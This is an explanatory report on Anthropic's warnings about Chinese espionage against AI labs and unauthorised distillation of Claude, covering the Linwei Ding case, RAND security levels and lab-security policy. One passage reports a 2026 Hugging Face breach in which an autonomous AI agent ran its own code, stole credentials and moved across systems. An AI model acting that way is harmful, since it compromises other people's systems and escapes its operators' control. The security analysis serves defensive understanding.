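# Anthropic's warnings about Chinese espionage and distillation of American AI models

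## What can be taken from an AI lab, and what Anthropic has warned of

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that develops the Claude family of language models. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to answer questions, hold conversations and write software. Since March 2025, Anthropic has told the US government that foreign adversaries have strong reasons to steal American AI labs' technology. Since February 2026, it has also accused named Chinese companies of training their own models on Claude's answers without permission. Breaking into a lab and buying a model's answers in bulk give the taker different things, though both are often called theft.

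### What a lab can lose

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Helen Toner directs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) divided the trade secrets behind such models into the finished models and the algorithms, data and hardware that go into making them. The hardware secrets are mainly chip designs, which are of little use to a thief without access to the most advanced factories. The Taiwanese company TSMC runs nearly all of those factories. The remaining secrets are a model's weights, the lab's algorithmic secrets and its training data. A lab can also lose control of its models' outputs, which it sells.

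Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. They are stored in a file on the lab's servers, probably several terabytes in size for today's leading models. A thief has to reach those servers, by hacking or with the help of someone who has access, and then move the file out, which Toner considers difficult but possible. A successful thief immediately has a working model to modify or build on, without needing the expert team, the months of research and the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into it. RAND, an American research institute, called weights the "crown jewels" of an AI developer's work in its 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights*.

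Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that make a model better or cheaper to train, such as a new design, a training recipe or a way of cleaning data. They matter because methods improve fast. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reports that better methods halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. A lab can secure its models' weights in one place, but its methods are spread across code, internal documents, chat messages and the memories of its staff. Some can be stated in a single sentence. An intruder can read them in a messaging system, a researcher can take them to a new employer, and an employee can accidentally reveal them at a party.

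Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists in AI and security and catalogued 44 ways such knowledge could get out. The specialists worried most about methods that target or use people: bribery, extortion, job applicants planted by a rival, and conversations that draw out more than the speaker meant to reveal.

Whoever steals a method still needs chips, data and capable engineers to use it, but can then apply it to one model after another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore regard some methods as more strategically valuable than any single model. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to improve the model. A rival that had learned of it before publication would not have gained a new model, but could have made every language model it trained from then on more useful.

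Training data includes trillions of words of text from the internet and elsewhere. It also includes examples written by experts for a lab and rankings of answers by people or models, which a rival could not easily gather alone. Labs store this material, but their suppliers also hold some of it, so a thief can steal it without attacking a lab. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading US labs. Toner judged that much of it could probably be used to train advanced models. A developer with such a collection can train on it directly and save the cost of commissioning it.

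Outputs are the answers a model gives, which AI labs sell to customers. Individuals mostly use an app, while companies connect their own software to the model through an API (application programming interface), which carries their requests to the model and returns its replies. One request and its reply make up an exchange, the unit in which Anthropic counts the activity it complains of. Collecting exchanges requires an account and a means of payment, but no break-in or accomplice on the staff, unlike taking weights, secret methods or private data.

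OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all treat using their models' answers to train a competing model as a breach of the contract that buyers accept. Anthropic also does not offer Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A developer in China can use a proxy service, a reseller that forwards requests and hides their origin. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, calls these resellers "transfer stations". Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the operators open thousands of accounts under false identities, pay with fake or stolen cards, and use API credentials stolen from legitimate customers. Some also copy the exchanges that pass through their systems and sell them,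 so a developer can get Claude's answers without sending it any requests. All this can involve fraud with victims, but it deceives the lab about who is buying, and the buyer still gets only the kind of answers an honest customer would get.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that outsiders can sometimes work out part of a model's design from its answers, speed or published test results. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the methods used to build the model. But nobody can reconstruct a frontier model from its answers. According to Toner, a rival that collects outputs can shorten or skip some stages of building its own model, chiefly creating training data, but has to carry out the rest itself.

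### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher.

Suppose a small model often gets timetable questions wrong. Its developer asks a stronger model, called the teacher, when a train will arrive if it leaves at 14:40 and the journey takes 95 minutes. The teacher replies that 95 minutes is an hour and 35 minutes, that an hour after 14:40 is 15:40, and that the train therefore arrives at 16:15. The developer saves the question and the reply, and does the same for many thousands of other questions. For each saved question, the developer's software then slightly adjusts the weights of the small model, called the student, to make it more likely to write the teacher's reply. If this works, the student will also answer timetable questions outside the collection. It will resemble the teacher on the kinds of questions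 the developer chose to ask, although it has its own weights and the developer never saw the teacher's.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) mentions all four ways a developer can use a teacher's output. The simplest is to collect answers for the student to imitate, so that it says 16:15 when asked about the train.

Reasoning traces carry more information than final answers. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer. In the train example, it is the conversion of 95 minutes and the additions that follow. A student that learns to write out such steps has a procedure it can try on other problems, which it would have to find for itself if it saw only final answers.

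The teacher can also score several of the student's attempts at a problem against a marking scheme. Training then makes the student more likely to produce attempts like the high-scoring ones. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. A model that assigns the scores is called a reward model.

The fourth use is to have the teacher write tasks for the student to train on. Reinforcement learning needs many problems, preferably with solutions that can be checked automatically, and a strong model can produce tens of thousands of them. A student that learns from the teacher's grades and tasks may never imitate a sentence the teacher wrote, so "copying" describes only part of what Anthropic objects to.

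None of these techniques is improper in itself. Researchers at Google developed an early form of distillation in 2015 for models that recognise images and speech, and labs now routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. Google's Gemini Flash models, for example, come from larger Gemini models. Academics also distil commercial models, and Toner reports that the field largely accepts this as long as they are not building a commercial rival. The NSA, CISA and the FBI call distillation legitimate and useful before describing what they consider its abuse.

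The dispute is therefore about permission. The agencies write of "malicious" distillation, Toner of "adversarial" distillation, and Anthropic of "illicit" distillation, its preferred term. Anthropic defines this as an "industrial-scale, covert campaign to extract a model's capabilities" and reproduce them in another model without authorisation. "Unauthorised distillation" is a more neutral term that covers any distillation the teacher's owner has not agreed to, whatever its scale and whether or not it is concealed.

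### The companies involved

Anthropic sells Claude in several versions. Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are the older lines, and Fable was its most capable model on general sale in September 2026. Another line, Mythos, was not open to the general public.

The accusations concern eight Chinese developers. DeepSeek is the start-up whose low-cost model unsettled the technology world in January 2025. Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models. MiniMax, whose models include M2, and StepFun, whose models include Step 4, are both in Shanghai. Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai outside China, develops the GLM series. The other three have large businesses besides language models. Alibaba, an e-commerce and technology group, makes the Qwen models; Xiaomi, which makes phones and other electronics, has a model family called MiMo; and SenseTime became known for image recognition. The US agencies name StepFun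 in their advisory, while Anthropic has publicly accused the other seven.

### The warnings

US export controls aim to slow the development of powerful AI in China by limiting sales there of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. They do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale, as Osmonbekov (2026) noted in Fortune.

Anthropic has connected its warnings with these controls from the beginning. The main ones are:

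- 6 March 2025: a submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was collecting proposals for a national AI plan. Anthropic (2025) called the coming generations of models "prime targets" and warned that the theft of even one frontier model could badly damage the export control regime, since the thief would gain the product of computing power that the controls had withheld. It asked for government help with the security of the labs.
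- 23 February 2026: a post on the company's website. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of unauthorised distillation of Claude and called for a joint response from AI companies, cloud providers and policymakers.
- 10 June 2026: a letter to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the chair and the senior opposition member of the US Senate Banking Committee. It made a similar accusation against Alibaba. The news agency Reuters reported on the letter two weeks later, in an article by Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.
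- September 2026: a report on misuse of Claude, with a section on distillation. Anthropic repeated its charges against DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba, with accounts of newer activity, and added Zhipu, Xiaomi and SenseTime.

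## State espionage against AI labs: the claim and the record

Anthropic has warned about state espionage mainly in its March 2025 submission to the White House, in a talk its chief executive gave four days later, and in the prospectus it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public.

In the submission, Anthropic gave two reasons a thief would want its next models. Investors already valued individual AI systems "in the high billions of dollars", and export controls were "doubling their appeal" to countries that could not buy the chips to train their own. Training a frontier model takes far more chips than running a copy for a modest number of users, so a state that cannot buy enough chips to train one may still have enough to run a stolen one. A single theft could therefore undermine the controls. The company added that developers who moved their weights abroad for cheap electricity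 might expose them to theft.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discussed the theft of methods rather than models at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy think tank, on 10 March 2025. He said that China was known for large-scale industrial espionage and that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". According to the Council's transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he was sure that people were trying to steal such secrets and thought "they may be succeeding". He gave no example and did not say whether he was reporting evidence or guessing.

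Anthropic's S-1 prospectus describes model weights as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage and theft, according to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), a newsletter article on the filing's references to China. A prospectus is a poor guide to how likely a risk is, because companies list every risk that investors might later complain they weren't told about. Anthropic's list runs to 93 pages (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) and covers human extinction and Amodei's reputation (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

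Taken together, these statements make an argument with four premises:

1. The secrets are worth a great deal.
2. They are small enough for someone to carry out unseen.
3. China's government wants them.
4. The labs cannot keep out a state that is determined to get in.

If all four are true, theft is likely and may already have happened.

### What a secret is worth

Amodei's figure of $100 million is easy to reach in a hypothetical case. A developer about to spend $200 million on training a model would save $100 million by using, just once, a method that halves the cost. Amodei also said that developers were reaching the point where a model costs a billion dollars or more to train. At a billion, the same method would save $500 million.

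By late 2026 the budgets were far larger. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Much of that will be spent on serving customers. If a tenth went to training that the method could make cheaper (an assumption, not a figure from the filing), the saving would be $40 billion.

A thief would gain less than this, because few methods halve the whole cost of training and the savings depend on the thief's own budget rather than the victim's. If a stolen method did halve the cost, a developer that spends $50 million on a model would save $25 million.

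The advantage is also temporary. Amodei said that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about fourfold a year, or by half every six months. At that rate, someone who steals a method that halves costs gains about six months on developers who keep up with the general trend. At the slower rate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reported for 2012 to 2023, the lead would be eight months.

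Money may be a poor measure of what a stolen method is worth to a Chinese developer, because export controls limit how many advanced chips the developer can buy at any price. A method that halves the computing power it needs is as useful as twice as many chips. Stolen methods can therefore weaken the controls, as stolen weights can, although Anthropic's submission stressed the theft of models.

The market value of an AI system is also a poor estimate of what its stolen weights would be worth. A thief could not openly sell the model, and newer ones would soon overtake it, but a government might want it for its own use. Anthropic's Mythos is unusually good at finding exploitable software flaws. Platformer argued in *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that its arrival meant the incentives to steal the company's weights "just went up significantly". An intelligence service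 with a copy could search for such flaws, and Anthropic could not see its requests or close its account.

So the premise about value holds, but the value is short-lived. A spy who wants to keep up with a lab has to steal repeatedly and risks getting caught each time.

### Getting the secrets out

A model's weights are far larger than a written description of its training method. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, takes up one terabyte if each parameter is stored in one byte. Transferring that much data at 100 megabits a second takes about 22 hours. A page of notes describing a training method takes up about three kilobytes.

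| What leaves the lab | Approximate size | Time at 100 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|
| One page of notes | 3 kilobytes | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| 5,000 pages of plain text | 15 megabytes | About 1 second |
| A trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter | 1 terabyte | About 22 hours |
| The same model at two bytes per parameter | 2 terabytes | About 44 hours |
| Four terabytes of training data | 4 terabytes | About 3 days and 17 hours |

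A lab can watch for a data transfer that lasts a day, but it cannot pick out one page among the messages its staff send every hour, let alone detect one that a researcher has memorised.

But size alone does not protect weights. A thief can use a faster line, send the file in pieces over several weeks or copy it to a disk that fits in a pocket. The last row of the table shows how much data hackers took from Mercor. Weights are harder to steal because a lab can keep them in one place and check everything that leaves it.

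Methods are protected differently, because a lab has a great deal of code and anyone who does not already know which few lines are worth $100 million has to work it out. An insider who helped write those lines knows, which may be why the specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about people.

### Whether China's government is after them

American officials have said for years that China's government steals technology. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, told a House committee in January 2024 that China's hacking programme was bigger than those of all other major nations combined. China's government denies stealing commercial secrets.

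US prosecutors have proved at least one case of attempted Chinese state espionage outside AI in criminal court. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, tried to obtain GE Aviation's design for jet-engine fan blades by inviting one of its engineers to China to give a talk. A jury in Ohio convicted him of attempted economic espionage in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2022. Prosecutors could show who employed Xu and what he had asked the engineer for.

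The evidence from AI labs is thinner. In October 2024 OpenAI reported that a group it called SweetSpecter had emailed its employees at their work and personal addresses earlier that year. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help and attached a file containing malware that could take screenshots and steal data. OpenAI said its filters had stopped the emails to work addresses before anyone received them. It described the group as a "suspected" adversary based in China, which does not attribute the emails to the Chinese government.

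The failed emails are evidence that the group tried to get inside a frontier lab. They do not show what it was looking for, since a hacker might also want customers' conversations or a way into other companies. An employee committed the best-documented theft from a developer of frontier models.

### The case of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national also known as Leon Ding, joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. Prosecutors said he began stealing from Google three years later, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. According to *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (Reuters, 2026), he took thousands of pages about the hardware and software of the data centres where Google trains its large models, including designs for its own chips. The charges did not concern a model's weights.

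According to the March 2024 indictment, Ding copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The uploads began in May 2022. Google found them only in December 2023, after learning that Ding had appeared at an investors' conference in Beijing as the head of his own company.

Ding founded that company, Zhisuan, in 2023, and it proposed to train large AI models. Business Today reported in *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) that prosecutors pointed to documents about copying and improving Google's computing platform for China's needs, and to Ding's application to a talent programme sponsored by the Chinese government. An internal memo also covered partnerships with public universities and local governments in China, according to PYMNTS.

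The prosecutors brought two sets of charges over the same material. Theft of trade secrets carries up to ten years in prison on each count, and prosecutors do not have to show any link to a foreign state. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years, but they must prove that the defendant intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government.

Ding's lawyers told the jury that the documents did not meet the legal definition of trade secrets. They accused Google and the prosecutors of turning the company's rules for employees into criminal law, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). On 29 January 2026, the jury deliberated for three hours and found Ding guilty on seven counts of each offence.

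Judge Vince Chhabria had doubted the espionage charges from early on. In April 2025 he said that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case over a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. In June 2026 he let the theft verdicts stand, writing that there was "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

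On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. No evidence at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that he meant to give secrets to anyone in it. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 he had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

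The timing weakened the prosecution's case, because it had to show what Ding intended when he took the files and, by the judge's account, he became interested in government money afterwards. His clumsiness also counted in his favour. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as Law360 reported in *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, by the lawyers Adams and Brown (2026), says the ruling shows how a defendant's ineptitude can weaken the proof that he was acting for a state.

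On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*.

In October the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities with ties to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). By then Ding was appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The State Department can impose sanctions without meeting a criminal court's standard of proof, so the sanctions do not restore the finding that the judge threw out.

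Headlines from January 2026 that say Ding stole AI secrets for China are therefore out of date. The court found that he stole them for private gain. The case still partly supports Anthropic's worry, because a government can acquire stolen technology without ordering the theft. If it offers grants, contracts and jobs to people who bring useful knowledge, some will bring knowledge that belongs to their employers. In an earlier ruling that let the espionage charges go to trial, Chhabria wrote that Ding seemed to be "benefiting himself through an opportunity PRC was providing" rather than trying to benefit China. That distinction decided the espionage counts, though it would have made little difference to Google if Zhisuan had succeeded.

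### Whether labs can keep a state out

An intrusion at OpenAI shows how exposed a lab's methods can be. Early in 2023, a hacker got into the company's internal messaging system and took details from a forum where employees discussed their latest work, the New York Times reported in July 2024. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government and had not taken customer data.

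If that belief was correct, one person without a state's resources read some of a leading AI lab's internal discussions. A professional intelligence service could presumably have done at least as well.

Anthropic has not promised to protect its model weights from every state. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it takes as its models become more capable, has included a security standard for weights that covers criminals, corporate spies and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* quotes the policy as leaving "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" out of scope. This exclusion covers an employee whom a foreign service has bribed or threatened. The post argues that Anthropic probably falls short even of the protection it did promise.

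Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous uses of AI, made a broader criticism in a 2024 talk titled *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. He said that securing them would not require new fundamental science. If he is right, labs are vulnerable because they have not yet done the necessary work, and the premise that they "cannot" keep out a state holds only for a particular period.

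Ordinary security measures can stop many attackers. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, a 2026 essay, reviewed 70 breaches of various organisations and concluded that three basic rules would have prevented or seriously hindered more than 65 per cent of them. It also describes a July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other developers. The company reported that an autonomous AI agent had run its own code there, stolen credentials and moved between systems at machine speed. Automation gives labs less time to react and more attackers to consider, because a small group can now attempt what once took a team.

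None of this measures how a lab would fare against a state's best hackers or a recruited employee. Outsiders have little evidence about that, because labs do not publish a full account of their defences or the attacks they detect. The premise is plausible for weights and stronger for methods, which dozens or hundreds of employees need to know to do their jobs.

### Thefts that need no state

Employees also take trade secrets from one American company to another. In one case that involved no foreign government, Anthony Levandowski, a leading engineer in Google's self-driving car project, downloaded thousands of files before he left in 2016 to found a company that Uber soon bought. He pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft in 2020 and received an 18-month sentence, 50% longer than Ding's. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

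xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in August 2025, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok language models after accepting a job at OpenAI. The next month xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it was hiring xAI's staff to obtain the company's secrets. OpenAI denied this. Neither allegation is a court finding.

Model weights have also leaked without a state's involvement. In February 2023 Meta gave researchers access to LLaMA, a family of language models, for noncommercial use. Within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public forum. Meta had already sent copies to many people outside the company, so the leak is weak evidence of how well a lab can guard weights that never leave its own servers.

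These cases offer explanations other than state espionage when a method appears in China. It may have come from a published paper, a former employee or a second American lab that had already learned of it, or a Chinese developer may have found it independently. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that DeepSeek was the first Chinese company able to produce the same kind of engineering innovations as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. He regarded the low cost of its model as part of the industry's usual decline in costs, and did not suggest that the company had achieved it through theft.

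### How much silence proves

None of these cases involves a state taking Anthropic's weights or secrets. Anthropic's submission, Amodei's talk and Zhou's summary of the prospectus do not mention such a theft. Anthropic has reported that state-backed hackers misused Claude against other organisations, but this did not involve stealing the company's technology.

Someone who shares Amodei's suspicion can reply that successful espionage is rarely detected or made public. The cases above partly support this. Google missed Ding's uploads for a year and a half, even though a judge later called the theft feeble. A trained spy would presumably have been harder to catch. OpenAI kept quiet about the intrusion into its messaging system for more than a year. A lab that discovers a theft has commercial reasons not to announce it, and an intelligence agency that learns of one may want to protect its source.

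A lack of public reports is weak evidence against a kind of theft that would rarely become public, as an example with invented numbers shows. If someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a state has stolen a particular lab's methods, and that only one in ten such thefts would be public by now, the lack of reports should lower their estimate to about 47 per cent. If the same person also starts at 50 per cent for stolen weights, but expects eight in ten of those thefts to become public, the lack of reports should lower that estimate to about 17 per cent.

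A lack of public reports does not make theft more likely, however. Anyone who thinks a state has probably stolen a lab's methods needs some other reason, such as the value of the secrets, China's conduct in other industries or the labs' weak defences. Those are good reasons for a lab to protect itself, but they do not establish that a theft has taken place. Amodei claims only that attempts at theft "may be succeeding".

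Anthropic may know more than it can disclose. It also wants tighter export controls on China, which are easier to argue for if people believe Chinese spies are at work in American labs. This interest does not make the warning false, but it is a reason to give an unsupported statement from the company less weight than a court's finding or a detailed incident report.

The wording of the prospectus, however, is slight evidence that Anthropic knew of no serious theft of its weights in October 2026. According to Zhou's summary, the company states as fact that outsiders have tried to copy and distil its models, but describes the weights only as targets. American investors can sue a company that presents a harm as merely possible when it knows the harm has already happened. The wording is no evidence about thefts Anthropic had not discovered, and little evidence about methods.

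Labs may find it harder to keep known thefts of weights quiet. Anthropic (2026) proposed in a June 2026 policy framework that any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights count as a "critical safety incident", and California and New York have passed laws that require large developers to report serious incidents to officials. But a lab can report only the thefts it notices, and it may see no sign of theft when an employee leaves with a method in his head.

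## Government help with lab security

An intelligence agency that is watching a thief may be able to tell a lab about a theft the lab missed. Anthropic asked for this kind of help in its March 2025 submission to the White House, which makes eight recommendations on lab security. Most concern things a company cannot buy, such as secret information, security clearances and official standards.

### What a lab cannot do alone

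A lab sees only the attacks it detects on its own systems. An intelligence agency may also know which hacking groups a foreign government runs, what tools they use and which companies they have attacked before. For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 specialists, including six information security experts from national security agencies. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the advanced state operations they knew of had never become public. A lab that plans its defences around published cases therefore lacks information about most of these operations.

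States can also put a lot of money and staff into an attack. RAND cites a US defence budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and a remark by Wray implying that China had more than 175,000 hackers. Once a state has found a flaw in widely used software, it can exploit the flaw against many targets, so each further attack costs little. A state can also keep trying. If each attempt had a 5 per cent chance of success (an invented figure), the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts would be 64 per cent.

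Defenses against a state are burdensome largely because they slow down the lab's own staff. At RAND's highest security level, a lab would keep its weights on a network with no outside connection, apart from the copies that serve customers. It would supervise everyone who entered the room where they were kept. Engineers could not plug in an outside device even to fix an urgent fault.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, calls the result a market failure. In its submission to the same White House consultation, it argued that labs are racing one another, so a lab that spent enough to keep out China's best hackers would risk falling behind. Part of the damage from a theft would fall on the public, which has no say in the lab's security budget.

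### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorts protections for a model's weights into levels by the strongest attacker each level could probably stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the lab could probably stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, never on staff laptops |
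| SL3 | Crime syndicates, corporate spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; eight layers |

RAND's security levels SL4 and SL5 differ in how much effort by a state they are meant to withstand. The most capable states can run the kind of operation SL4 is meant to stop more than 100 times a year, but they can give top priority to only a handful of operations. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably take help from the national security community.

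The levels rest on the judgement of experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's priority operation. The scale covers only model weights. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues proposed five parallel levels for secret methods.

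### What Anthropic claims for its own security

Anthropic's security standard is AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It is separate from RAND's SL3. Anthropic's levels began as a ranking of how dangerous models are, while RAND's levels rank attackers. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to a commercial model when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

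A lab that meets the standard is "highly protected" against most attackers who try to steal its weights, but not against a state that singles it out or against certain insiders. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic widened the exclusion of insiders in what it called a minor revision. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

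On RAND's scale, the protection Anthropic claims is close to SL3 against outside attackers, short of SL3 against employees, and well below SL4. Under its own standard, Anthropic therefore does not promise to stop the attacker it warned the White House about, a state that sets out to steal its models.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, separates Anthropic's own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for any developer whose models could replace the scarce experts needed to create new biological or chemical weapons, or could greatly accelerate AI research. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting these recommendations unless other developers do the same.

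In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had reached the threshold for AI research, based on its expectations for future models. It recommends roughly SL4 security for developers that reach this threshold, but has not promised to reach that level itself. A commenter on *The Checklist*, an essay about what an AI developer must get right, argued that a lab needs at least SL5 once its models speed up AI research more than fivefold.

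Anthropic's defence is that a company may not be able to reach the higher security levels alone. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting the policy in February 2026, the company cited RAND's view that SL5 would need government help.

In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main systems under extreme security and planned to run some models for use in isolated environments "in the near future", but it had put little work into the matching physical security. The company still declines to promise "a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

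### The eight recommendations and what became of them

On 23 July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), for which the Trump administration had collected the submissions. The plan recommends actions to federal agencies, but it doesn't bind the labs or provide funding. Its section "Protect Commercial and Government AI Innovations" recommends that defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) work with leading developers against hackers and insider threats. CAISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute, is part of NIST, the US government's standards institute.

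**Threat-sharing channels.** Anthropic wanted classified and unclassified channels between labs and intelligence agencies, modelled on the centres through which banks and power companies already exchange warnings. A timely warning about a hacking group could help labs protect their weights, methods and data. But agencies often withhold details that would expose their sources, and a warning without details may be of little use. The White House recommended a sharing centre for AI threats under the Department of Homeland Security, but intended it for critical infrastructure in general rather than for frontier labs. In 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a public advisory of the kind Anthropic wanted, although it covers distillation, which uses the answers labs sell, rather than break-ins.

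Labs would also work with American agencies and their Five Eyes partners (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) to monitor what adversaries' AI can do. This might reveal a theft afterwards, if a foreign model showed signs of an unpublished method that a lab recognised as its own, but it would not prevent one. Labs would also have a conflict of interest, because they would help assess their own competitors and they benefit when the government thinks those competitors are close behind. The Action Plan's recommendation on foreign AI intelligence names only American agencies.

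Anthropic asked the government to make foreign rivals' AI development a top priority for intelligence collection, partly to support export controls. Knowing what a foreign intelligence service is looking for would help labs decide whether to guard weights or methods first. But analysts who work on this have less time for other threats. The White House adopted much of the idea, telling agencies to "prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects" that may affect national security. Intelligence priorities are secret, so outsiders cannot easily check how high the subject now ranks.

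**Faster clearances.** A security clearance lets someone receive classified information after a background check. With more cleared staff, a lab could act on secret warnings, and the checks might catch some people vulnerable to bribery or pressure. Clearances would help most with protecting methods. But the US government rarely clears foreign citizens, who make up much of the AI research workforce, and a cleared engineer cannot explain a secret warning to uncleared colleagues who have to fix the problem. The Action Plan does not recommend speeding up clearances for lab staff.

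Anthropic asked NIST for physical and cyber security standards for AI clusters, which are large groups of linked chips that train models or run them for customers. The standards would mainly protect weights and training data. IFP points out that existing federal standards leave gaps against the most sophisticated attackers, and that classified data centres do not have to deliver the speed and scale AI needs. A detailed standard also takes years to write and can go out of date quickly.

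The White House recommended new standards for high-security AI data centres, but only those for military and intelligence use. In August 2025 NIST proposed additions for AI to its catalogue of security controls, and in December it published a draft guide to managing AI's cyber risks. Both are meant for many kinds of organisations, not only the few labs that a leading state might attack.

Private groups have aimed for stronger security. *Setting the Foundation of a New National Strategy on AI* (2025), from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, describes a task force that would enable labs to reach SL5 within one to three months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first draft of a standard for data centres at that level.

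**Standards for confidential computing.** Ordinary encryption protects a model's weights while they are stored or sent between machines. But to run the model, a computer has to decrypt them into its memory, where an intruder who controls the machine can copy them. Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted until they enter a protected area of the hardware. The hardware first produces a signed record of the software it is running, and a separate system releases the decryption key only if that software is on an approved list. An intruder elsewhere in the machine, or a dishonest data-centre administrator, would find only scrambled data.

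Anthropic wanted NIST to write technical standards for confidential computing, to protect both model weights and customers' data. RAND's specialists overwhelmingly supported the technology in 2024, though it was not yet ready for production. By March 2025, according to IFP, it worked across a rack of the newest Nvidia chips but was not robust enough for a whole cluster. Physical tampering remained a danger. Confidential computing also cannot protect a method that a researcher has memorised.

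The Action Plan did not take up this request. Anthropic considered studying whether it could use confidential computing throughout its research, but its *Previous goals* shows that it chose two other security projects in April 2026.

**Procurement incentives.** The government would reward better security by requiring it in the systems that federal agencies buy. This costs little to administer and gives labs a commercial reason to act. However, a lab may secure the government's copy of a model but leave the same weights less well protected on its commercial servers, where a thief could still steal them. The defence authorisation act of December 2025 directed the Pentagon to develop physical and cyber security requirements for the AI it acquires and write them into contracts, which comes close to what Anthropic proposed.

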